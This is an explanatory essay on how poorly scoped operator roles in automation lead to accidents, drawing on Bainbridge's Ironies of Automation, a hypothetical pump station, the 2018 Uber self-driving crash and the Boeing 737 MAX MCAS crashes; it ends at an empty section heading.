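# Scoping automation and AI before they are built: how poorly specified operator roles lead to unsafe systems

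## What is settled when an automated system is scoped?

Automation means giving machines work that people used to do, such as controlling a process, watching it for trouble, and choosing what to do next. It seldom removes people altogether. Someone still supervises the machine, maintains it, and takes over when it reaches its limits. That person is the operator, whether they work in a cockpit, in a control room, or at a desk far from the machinery. The firm that runs the system is the operating company.

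Scoping determines much of what the operator's job will be like. Before anyone draws a screen or writes any code, the project team decides what the machine will do and what people will still have to do. It also decides, or fails to decide, how many people there will be, what training they will get and what power they will have to intervene. These choices fall within human factors, the discipline that studies how people interact with the rest of a system and applies the findings to design. Johnsen and Winge (2023), in *Human Factors and safety in automated and remote operations*, report from interviews in the oil and gas industry that projects sometimes define the problem and the concept without human factors specialists.

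*Safety by Design*, a book on automation, AI and remote operation by Johnsen, Alsos and colleagues, lists inadequate scoping first among the failures that accident investigations repeatedly find. That claim is hard to test without distinguishing "scope", "design" and "operator error" from one another.

### The terms, and a pump station

Suppose a company owns a small station that pumps fuel from storage tanks into a pipeline. On every shift, an attendant starts and stops the pumps, walks round the site, and shuts everything down if something leaks. The company wants to automate the pumping and supervise this and several other stations from a control room 80 kilometres away. The station is imaginary, but most of the problems described below come from real installations.

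The project begins in the concept stage, before detailed design, when its purpose, functions and ways of working are still open. The company can still keep an attendant by day, automate the pumps but not the valves, or drop the idea. ISO 11064, the international standard for designing control centres, divides the work into successive phases of clarification, analysis, conceptual design, detailed design and construction, and operation. Johnsen and Aminoff (2024), in *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to Ensure Safety in Automation*, place both the scope and a first division of work between people and machines in the clarification phase. They expect the team to revise that division during analysis.

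Scoping an automated system means deciding which problem it addresses, which functions it covers, and which people and organisations it involves. A function is something the whole system must achieve, whoever or whatever does it, such as keeping a tank below its upper limit or detecting a leak. A task is a piece of work that a particular person does, such as reading a level gauge or telephoning a technician. When a function is automated, it must still be achieved, but the tasks change. If a pressure sensor takes over leak detection, the attendant no longer walks round the site to check for leaks, but people gain new tasks, such as judging remotely whether a pressure alarm is genuine.

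Function allocation means deciding who does what. *Updating the Function Allocation Technical Bases and Regulatory Guidance* (2025) summarises US nuclear guidance, which defines the term as assigning responsibility for a function to personnel, automation, or a combination of the two. The best-known aid is Fitts's list, which compares what people and machines each do well.

An operator role consists of tasks and the information, time, authority, skills and support needed to do them. For example, if operators must stop the pumps when they suspect a leak, defining their role also means establishing that they can recognise a leak from 80 kilometres away, have enough time to act, and may halt a delivery without first asking the sales department.

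A concept of operations is a document that describes who will use the planned system, how they will use it, and what happens in normal and abnormal conditions. For the pump station, it might take a few pages to describe an ordinary night, a pump that trips, a lost data link, and a maintenance visit. *CRIOP*, a Norwegian method for checking control rooms (Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues, 2025), notes that some projects use "concept of operations" as another name for the scope. The two overlap, but a team can define a system's boundary precisely and still not know what a night shift will be like for the people working there.

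The last term, operational design domain, comes from road vehicles. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated driving, defines it as the operating conditions for which a particular driving automation feature was designed, including weather, geography, time of day and type of road. At the pump station, the domain might be certain grades of fuel, air temperatures above minus 20 degrees, and a working data link. Under the University of York's guidance on safety assurance, the vehicle must detect when the conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, either by returning control to a driver or by some other route. BSI (2023), the British standards body, distinguishes the conditions a system was built for from those where it is deployed, which may be harsher. If the temperature at the site falls to minus 30 in winter, somebody will have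 to run the pumps by hand, or the station will have to stop. Each limit therefore creates either a shutdown or a task for a person, and the scope should state which.

### Functions, tasks and the organisation around them

A scope must settle three things: the functions, the operator's tasks, and the organisational conditions, meaning staffing, training, authority and suppliers. In Norwegian practice this is called the man, technology and organisation (MTO) view. Johnsen and colleagues reason that accidents come from interactions among these parts, so poor training or unclear procedures make a bad interface worse. They warn that too narrow a scope may miss safety-critical issues. In *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, Johnsen and Park (2025) likewise want the project definition to cover all of MTO and to include the allocation of tasks between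 people and technology. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, reviews similar topics when it assesses an applicant's human factors programme. Its twelve headings include function allocation, task analysis, staffing and qualifications, procedures and training.

Deciding which functions to automate starts with the reason for automating. The United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, tells readers to ask why they want to automate a function, and is sceptical of the usual answer, that it will reduce human error, because the errors may move to another part of the system and have different consequences there. At the pump station, the reason could be to save on wages, steady the flow or keep people away from fuel vapour, and each leads to a different system. If vapour is the worry, automating the pumps but leaving the valves to be turned by hand achieves little. Johnsen and Winge likewise note that remote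 operation does not necessarily improve safety if someone must still work close to the hazard.

The operator's tasks depend on what "remote" means, which project teams can leave vague. Johnsen and colleagues distinguish remote support, where people on site do the work and distant experts advise; remote monitoring, where people on site do the work and others watch from afar; and remote control, where the distant operator runs the plant. Project teams could describe any of these as "remote supervision" in a budget request. ICAO adds that people responsible for a task need the authority to carry it out. In a control room, that means adequate information and a way to override the machine.

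Of the organisational conditions, staffing shows most clearly why a scope has to cover more than equipment. One staffing question is how many stations one person can supervise. Massterly, a Norwegian company that supervises ships from shore, has approached the equivalent question for vessels in stages. According to WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, shore-based operation of one vessel was approved in July 2025, an expansion to two vessels per operator followed in October, and a three-vessel trial began in February 2026. The project's coordinator, Frikk Sandvik, had expected a technology project but found that the real work was in procedures, mindsets and trust between the teams at sea and on shore.

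Suppose the pump station's scope covers only technology. It includes an automatic controller to replace the local panel, level, pressure and flow sensors, a data link, and an alarm in the control room whenever a reading passes its limit. A contractor could price and build this system, and it might work perfectly on the day of handover.

Several things are missing, including any account of what the remote operator needs to see. Johnsen and Winge describe installations where control room operators could not tell whether a pump was running, and could neither see nor control the position of cargo valves remotely. They had to contact a colleague in the field. The automated pump station has no such colleague, because the project abolished the job. At the Tosco Avon refinery in California, where an accident killed one operator and injured 46 people, staff could read some temperatures only at panels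 out in the plant.

The attendant also noticed things that no sensor reports. Remote operators can't see, hear, smell or feel the equipment, and a worn bearing can often be heard before it affects the flow reading. The attendant's job description never mentioned listening to the bearings, so nobody thinks to transfer that task.

Someone also has to decide who goes to the site at three in the morning. It may be a control room operator, but Johnsen and Winge found that staff in remote centres quickly lose their practical skills and cannot do a full outside job when they return to the field. It may be a maintenance supplier, in which case the contract has to include night call-outs and someone has to decide who may restart the pumps. A scope that covers only the technology does not postpone these decisions for long. In a worked example, Johnsen and colleagues point out that room layout, task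 analysis and workload analysis all depend on how the company intends to operate. If nobody has decided that, the designers have to guess, and if they draw a room with one chair, they have in effect set the station's staffing policy.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what happens to the operator under this kind of scoping. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about chemical and power plants.

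Bainbridge's argument begins with designers who regard the operator as unreliable and try to automate as much of the job as they can. But designers make mistakes too, and they can automate only what they know how to automate. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and often little support for them. Most of this work is monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

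Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few actions and no overshoot, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Someone who has only watched for several years may have become a novice again. Knowledge of the plant fades in the same way. The operator also needs what human factors specialists now call situational awareness, a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. This takes time to build, and Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over when an alarm sounds has not had that time and must act on very little information.

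If automatic control has failed, something is probably wrong with the plant, and the situation calls for unusual actions. The operator who takes over should be more skilled and less burdened than average, but is instead less practised and has more to do.

Monitoring is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to detect problems, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, Bainbridge calls monitoring the computer's decisions "an impossible task". The company installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so the person cannot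 check its decisions as they are made and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was too poor for the job, it is unclear how reliable that assessment is.

She expected the problem to get worse over time. The first people to supervise an automated plant are its former manual operators, who rely on skills that their successors will never acquire. Systems that rarely fail also give their operators little practice, so the most successful automation may need the largest investment in training.

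Bainbridge's argument, which draws on laboratory findings and plant experience, establishes that an operator role made up of the tasks left over from automation will tend to require abilities that the same automation erodes. She does not measure accident rates, and it does not follow from her argument that automation makes systems less safe overall. Johnsen and Winge cite an automatic system on the F-16 fighter that has prevented four crashes into the ground. They also cite a comparative analysis in which automated control of oil wells cut the risk of human failure by about 90 per cent, though that figure still needs testing in operation.

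Bainbridge also says when the difficulty can be avoided. If a process is simple and cheap to stop, the system should stop it automatically. If failures develop within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. Where no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. Manual shutdown suits processes that can wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. To maintain operators' skills, she suggests a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. The pump station is an easier case by these standards because its pumps, unlike an aircraft in flight, can usually stop without much harm. The hard part for its operator is the restart.

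Later writers have extended the argument beyond industrial control. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies it to training, procedures and design, which often treat the variability of human performance as a liability even though they depend on it. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies it to AI agents that do office work while a human monitors them. In Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, the safety researcher Gunhild Sætren argues that an emergency button is not enough to give a person control, because they also need real authority, awareness of the situation, and time.

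### Three different faults

When an operator fails to prevent an accident, people readily say that the role was badly defined. That can mean three different things.

The operator's role may never have been specified. For example, a pump station's alarm might sound at night when no document, contract or training course establishes who should respond or what they are allowed to do. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes such a role as an arbitrary collection of tasks.

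A team can also specify the role clearly but wrongly. For example, the document might require one operator to watch the pressure trends of six stations all night and catch a slow leak by eye, which nobody could do.

The remaining possibility is that the team specified the role well but the company did not carry it out. For example, the plan might call for two operators and yearly practice at manual starting, but five years later there is only one operator and the practice has lapsed. Johnsen and Winge report that Norway's petroleum safety regulator found a similar problem when it reviewed alarm systems at 54 installations. The systems often fell short of the companies' own requirements, with high alarm rates and many alarms that stayed active. Only one installation received no criticism.

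Safety researchers call this a gap between work as imagined, in procedures and plans, and work as done. The gap alone does not show who was at fault. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. On paper, the role was properly specified and the operators were departing from it. She took the case as a sign of how much skill matters to people whose job is otherwise very boring and very responsible, which suggests that the specification was wrong. A fair test is whether a competent crew could have done the job as written with the staffing, time and equipment that the plan promised. If not, the specification was at fault, even if the actual crew departed from it.

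The sections on accidents use this distinction because the remedies differ and because only a missing or mistaken specification counts as a failure of scoping. Investigators' wording often doesn't make clear which kind of failure occurred. "Inadequate training", a common finding, could mean that the project never considered what the operator would need to know, that it considered this but prescribed too little training, or that a company later cancelled the course.

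## What happens when the person supervising a machine has no workable job?

Shortly before ten at night on 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat with a television show streaming on her phone. The main source for what happened is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not assign blame. The case is a hard test for the idea that poorly specified operator roles lead to unsafe systems, because Uber had put the role in writing and Vasquez was plainly not performing it.

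### The last six seconds

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with its own sensors and driving software. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) on a dry, lit road with a 45 mph limit. Its radar and its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, both detected Herzberg early enough for the car to react.

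| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | None yet | None yet | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Lidar detects her |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | |
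| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering round is no longer possible; software withholds braking |
| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
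| 0.02 | | | Vasquez turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The changing labels affected how the software predicted movement. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, one of the technical reports behind the final one, explains that the software combined an object's past positions with a goal that depended on the object's class. The goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for instance, was to follow the lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the past positions. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, because Uber's designers had made no provision for jaywalking. For more than four seconds, the software detected an object in the road but did not identify that it was crossing.

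By the time the software recognised the hazard, only hard braking could have prevented the collision, and Uber had restricted it. Its engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 g, or a very abrupt change in deceleration. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added this delay because false alarms could have made the car brake violently for no reason. If the hazard was still there after that second, the car braked up to its limit only if this would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car gave no alert when the delay began, so the first warning Vasquez could have had came a fifth of a second before the car hit Herzberg.

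The Volvo also had a factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons: the two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. Uber had resolved both conflicts with Volvo's system by the time it resumed road testing nine months after the crash. It had changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo which system took priority, and it left Volvo's braking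 on.

### The operator's job as Uber defined it

Uber's procedures required the operator to monitor both the road and the automation, and to take over in an emergency. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*, emergencies included a car running a red light, straying into another lane or making any other unsafe manoeuvre. Operators had to keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake. They also had to record unusual events on a tablet in the centre of the dashboard, and to enforce part of the operational design domain. The software would not engage off the mapped routes, but the operator had to stop testing in heavy rain or snow.

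Operators also had to watch for jaywalkers, because Uber had not designed the software to expect people to cross away from crosswalks. Uber trained operators for this task with motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers during real tests. The company therefore knew that people jaywalked and relied on the operator to make up for the gap in the software, which was in effect a decision about function allocation.

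The operator had little information to do this with. The NTSB describes a tablet that displayed the route and the car's movement along it, but mentions no display of what the software had detected. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the software had mislabelled something. An operator who saw a pedestrian ahead therefore had to wait long enough to judge whether the car had detected her too. Vasquez responded well when the system did alert her. About 19 minutes before the crash, it warned her that the automation was disengaging, and she took control within three seconds.

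The operator would probably have had enough time to stop on Mill Avenue if she had been looking at the road. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg about 74 metres ahead and just entering the adjacent lane. The NTSB calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend would have stopped the car before it reached Herzberg, and that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The 1.9-second figure looks cautious, because it appears to subtract the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time to impact, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. Herzberg was also visible. In a test at the same hour four days later, a police officer driving slowly could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away, though that officer knew what to look for.

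Vasquez's shifts at Uber ran from 4 p.m. to 2.30 a.m., four days a week. Uber recommended a break every two and a half hours but required one only after four and a half hours of continuous driving.

Uber could check whether operators were paying attention by using a camera that faced the driver's seat in each car, but it seldom did. Managers told the NTSB that they spot-checked the recordings, but the checks usually followed a report of misconduct, and Uber could not document how often they took place. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber's policy called for dismissing them, but it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

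### From two operators to one

When Vasquez joined Uber in June 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat ready to take over. The other sat in the passenger seat, logged events on a laptop, called out road signs, flagged abnormal driving and talked to the base. Uber merged the two roles that autumn, and Vasquez switched to working alone on 25 October, less than five months before the crash. Fortune (2019) noted that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car.

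Uber told the NTSB that it switched to single operators because this let it put more cars on the road and because the new tablet had made logging simple enough for the driver to do. The NTSB's final and operations reports describe no workload analysis, trial or risk assessment behind the change. The reasoning they record covers the logging task, which the tablet did make easier, but not the second person's unlisted contributions as someone else watching the road and as a witness. The NTSB concluded that the change removed a layer of protection and added to the remaining operator's work, since she now had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

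The second operator may have mattered most as a witness. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* notes that Uber had encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules. With one person in each car, nobody was there to see a violation, and the camera checks depended largely on such reports. Vasquez probably would not have streamed a show for 40 minutes beside a colleague, though no evidence settles the point.

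When it resumed testing, Uber reversed the decision and put two people in every car. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two, and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also cut its maximum test speed to 25 mph. Pennsylvania's July 2018 testing guidance similarly called for a second person above 25 mph, unless the company could show that it gave its drivers enhanced training. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber acknowledged that it had underestimated how hard the operators' job would be.

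### How long people can monitor reliable automation

An operator's vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens, declines with time, hence the half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited. Automation complacency means monitoring a system too little, typically because it seldom fails. It depends mainly on the system's record, so it can be present from the first minute of a shift.

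The NTSB reviewed the research on complacency and concluded that it consistently shows people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found complacency in a simulation where people monitored several industrial systems at once, and in 2001 Metzger and Parasuraman found it in air traffic control. People are less complacent when the task is simple. They get worse at detecting failures as failures become rarer, so a supervisor tends to become less attentive as the system improves. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times with the automation on.

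These findings don't establish how long a test driver can safely supervise a car, because the laboratory participants were watching a display rather than a road, and missing a signal had no consequences for them. But Uber required a break only after nine times the half-hour limit, and nothing in the research suggests that hovering their hands over the wheel would keep drivers alert for that long. Consistent with these findings, three former Uber operators described exhaustion, boredom and a false sense of security in a press report reposted by the AI Incident Database, though three people who chose to speak to a reporter are a small and possibly unrepresentative group. A human factors review published by Visual Expert criticises the Tempe police for ignoring the well-documented drop in performance among people who supervise self-driving cars.

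The half-hour limit explains less about this night because, although Vasquez had been on the road for about 45 minutes, the car had driven itself without interruption for only 19 of them. If the automation wore down her attention, it probably did so over months of uneventful loops.

### The phone and the specification

The NTSB said the probable cause was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber had contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and the lack of an adequate way to deal with their complacency. It traced all three failures to a poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving group had no formal safety plan and no dedicated manager for operational safety. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management,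 also did that job. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight of testing by Arizona's transport department.

The case against Vasquez is strong. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet, but its log shows that she had not touched it since the disengagement 19 minutes earlier. According to the video service's records, a show was streaming from 9.16 p.m. until after the crash. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the phone, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. On the previous loop, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu* (Sperling, 2018) reports the police finding that she looked up half a second before impact, while the NTSB puts it at one second, which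 was also too late.

She also knew the rule against using phones, which was covered in her training and on a poster beside the drivers' lounge. The NTSB calls her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which seems too generous. The stream began about three minutes before the car reached a public road, and she had put the phone in place even earlier, while parked in the garage. She made this choice in advance. Vigilance experiments do not explain it, because they measure lapses in people who are trying to pay attention. Months of uneventful driving may well have made the choice feel safe.

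The courts dealt only with Vasquez's conduct. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. A judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Uber faced no criminal charges and quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Streetsblog SF (2019).

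Her guilt does not settle whether the job was workable. A competent operator who was watching the road could have avoided this collision, but Uber's plan required one person to stay that attentive for hours at a time, night after night, which even a competent operator is much less likely to manage. Uber had switched off the Volvo's automatic braking, restricted its own system's braking and removed the second operator, so stopping the car depended entirely on one person's attention. A sneezing fit would have been as dangerous for those few seconds as looking at a phone. Uber made few checks but still found 18 violations, which should have warned it that inattention was not confined to one employee.

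On this evidence, the Tempe crash was partly a scoping failure. Uber specified the operator's role clearly but wrongly, and made it worse in October 2017 by redefining the role around the logging task. The discarded tracking data was instead an error of detailed design, and the neglected camera checks were a failure to carry out a sensible plan. Vasquez herself decided to stream a show, but a specification that allowed for inattentive operators would have given Herzberg a better chance of surviving.

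## What happens when designers assume how fast an operator will react?

When Boeing designed the 737 MAX, it assumed that the two pilots would recognise a particular flight-control fault and correct it within a few seconds. The fault occurred on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, it occurred on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157.

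### What MCAS did

The MAX is an updated 737 with larger engines, which Boeing mounted further forward and higher so they would clear the ground. In steep manoeuvres the engines tended to push the nose up, and the control column resisted the pilot's pull less smoothly than the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), requires. To fix this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which monitored the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grew too large while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian safety committee's final report on the Lion Air crash, gives a second reason for MCAS, which is that it made the MAX handle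 so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training.

The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. If that sensor read too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when nothing was wrong. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again. To stop it for good, they had to flip two cutout switches, and they then had to adjust the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts a nose-down command on a 737, but Boeing had to disable that feature while MCAS was operating.

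### A function that grew

Boeing originally limited MCAS to moving the stabiliser 0.6 degrees, out of a possible 4.2 degrees nose-down. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft needed more help at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Two uncorrected activations could now push the stabiliser to its stop. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities convened by the FAA, wrote in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that a relatively benign function had become much more aggressive.

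The change also made the effects of a slow response worse. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would have reached the original limit in just over two seconds and took about nine to reach the new one. Pilots who hesitated had up to four times as much movement to undo.

Investigators differ on how far Boeing reconsidered the pilots' role. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), pilots evaluated the hazards again in a motion simulator after the change, and Boeing kept the same severity rating. KNKT found that the simulator tests never covered the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated MCAS activation, which should have tested their assumption that pilots would trim out each activation. Instead, they relied on that assumption to judge repeated activation no worse than a single one.

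Few people knew the full extent of the change. Boeing briefed the FAA's flight-test staff but did not update the stabiliser safety assessment, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about it. According to Reuters, the joint review said that MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the certification documents. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the review found the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's certification work properly. Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, who investigated the programme for 18 months, learned that even Boeing's chief project engineer did not know, when he approved MCAS, that it relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly. Management of change, the formal assessment of a change before anyone makes it, is meant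 to prevent this.

Pilots knew the least about MCAS. On 30 March 2016, within hours of the programme's leaders approving the more powerful MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS ran automatically in the background, that crews would not normally encounter it, and that existing procedures covered any failure. It also had a commercial reason. An employee's summary of a 2013 meeting warned that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had called it new. That may well be true, but those disclosures did not help pilots, whose manual and training left MCAS out.

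### The four-second pilot

Boeing took its assumptions about pilots from FAA guidance and used them for all its models. The NTSB lists four:

- Pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it by using the controls normally, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve a heavy control column, for instance by re-trimming.
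- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

The guidance allowed one second to recognise a problem and another three to react. The joint review found no studies to support those figures, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How a dumbed down calculation helped Boeing certify 737 Max jet*. This may be because they come from the FAA's guidance on testing autopilots, under which pilots wait at least three seconds after recognising a failure in climb or cruise before they correct it. The minimum delay is presumably there to check that the aircraft can tolerate a pilot who is not ready to react immediately. It does not show that airline pilots will act within three seconds, although KNKT describes Boeing as using it that way.

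The assumed response determined how severe the fault appeared. Manufacturers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how rare the failure must be and how closely they must analyse it. Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning that it could reduce control or add to the crew's workload. A major failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but a hazardous one only once in 10 million. The rating also exempted Boeing from two detailed analyses, one tracing the effects of each component's failure and the other working back from an accident to its possible causes. KNKT concluded that the first would have exposed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, and that a more severe rating should have ruled out that design.

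Boeing's reasoning was circular. It gave the fault a mild rating because it assumed pilots would handle the problem, and because of that rating, Boeing did not have to provide the second sensor or the training that would have helped them.

KNKT also points out that the probability calculations leave out human error, even when the crew is what stops a failure from becoming an accident. In effect, pilots are assumed never to fail. A rough calculation shows how reliable they would have had to be. Boeing reported 25 activations of the stall warning on 737s over 17 years and 240 million flight hours, most of them caused by faulty angle-of-attack sensors. That is about one per 10 million hours, and perhaps half that for the one sensor MCAS was using. Under FAA guidance, a catastrophic failure should happen less than once in a billion hours. For MCAS to meet that standard with one sensor, crews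 could have failed to cope with only one or two of every hundred false activations. Nobody had shown that airline crews were that reliable. The FAA's guidance also rules out designs in which any single failure can be catastrophic, however rare it is.

### What the simulator left out

Boeing tested the assumption in an engineering simulator. The company made the stabiliser move as if MCAS had activated, and the pilots felt the column grow heavy, saw the trim wheel turn and noticed the nose dropping. Boeing told the NTSB that it was studying how pilots responded to the movement, whatever had caused it. The tests therefore left out the false sensor reading and its other effects in the cockpit.

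| | Simulator tests | Accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Stabiliser speed | 0.20 degrees per second | 0.27 degrees per second |
| Largest movement per activation | 0.6 degrees, according to KNKT | Up to 2.5 degrees |
| Activations | One at a time | More than 20 on Lion Air, four on Ethiopian |
| Stick shaker, which rattles the column to warn of a stall | No | Yes, from around take-off |
| Warnings that airspeed and altitude readings disagree | No | Yes |

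Pilots in the simulator had few distractions and one obvious problem to solve, while the pilots in the air first had to work out which of several problems was the real one. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses.

Boeing also had evidence that a slower response could be dangerous. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator and rated the result catastrophic, because the aircraft gained too much speed to recover. Boeing's internal documents recorded this finding for years alongside a typical reaction time of about four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure criticised Boeing for never telling the FAA or its customers, while acknowledging that it was not required to. That single run showed that the rating could jump by two levels between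 four seconds and ten, though not how often pilots would be that slow. Boeing should therefore have measured how long ordinary crews took to respond.

### How three crews responded

The fault first appeared on the Lion Air aircraft the evening before the crash, on a flight from Denpasar to Jakarta. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 activations to find the solution. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told them what to do. They used the cutout switches, turned the trim wheel by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

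The next morning's captain responded quickly, but not in the way Boeing had assumed. He pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first activation, but did not use the trim switches until MCAS had moved the stabiliser for ten seconds. KNKT calls the delay understandable, since he was reacting to a heavy column and did not know that MCAS existed. Pulling back could hold the nose up against one activation, but not against several that the pilots had not fully trimmed out.

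The alerts also pointed to the wrong problem. The airspeed readings disagreed, so the captain called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and the first officer took several minutes to find and start the checklist. The runaway-stabiliser procedure would have helped, but a typical runaway is continuous, whereas MCAS stopped whenever the pilots trimmed and resumed five seconds later. The stick shaker may also have drowned out the sound of the turning trim wheel. A message that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed might have helped, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge, which Lion Air had not bought.

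The captain kept control for several minutes by trimming after each activation. He then handed over to the first officer without mentioning how much trimming this took. The first officer trimmed too briefly, and the force needed on the column rose above 100 pounds (45 kilograms), past the regulatory limit of 75 pounds.

The Ethiopian crew had an advantage over the Lion Air crew. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA had ordered a flight manual revision that described the symptoms and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. After the second activation, the Ethiopian pilots discussed the switches and evidently used them, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling hard to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder captured two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that someone had switched the power back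 on. MCAS activated five seconds later, and the aircraft dived. Telling pilots about the fault had helped them identify it, but it was still harder to counter than Boeing had assumed.

### How much was due to the crews and maintenance?

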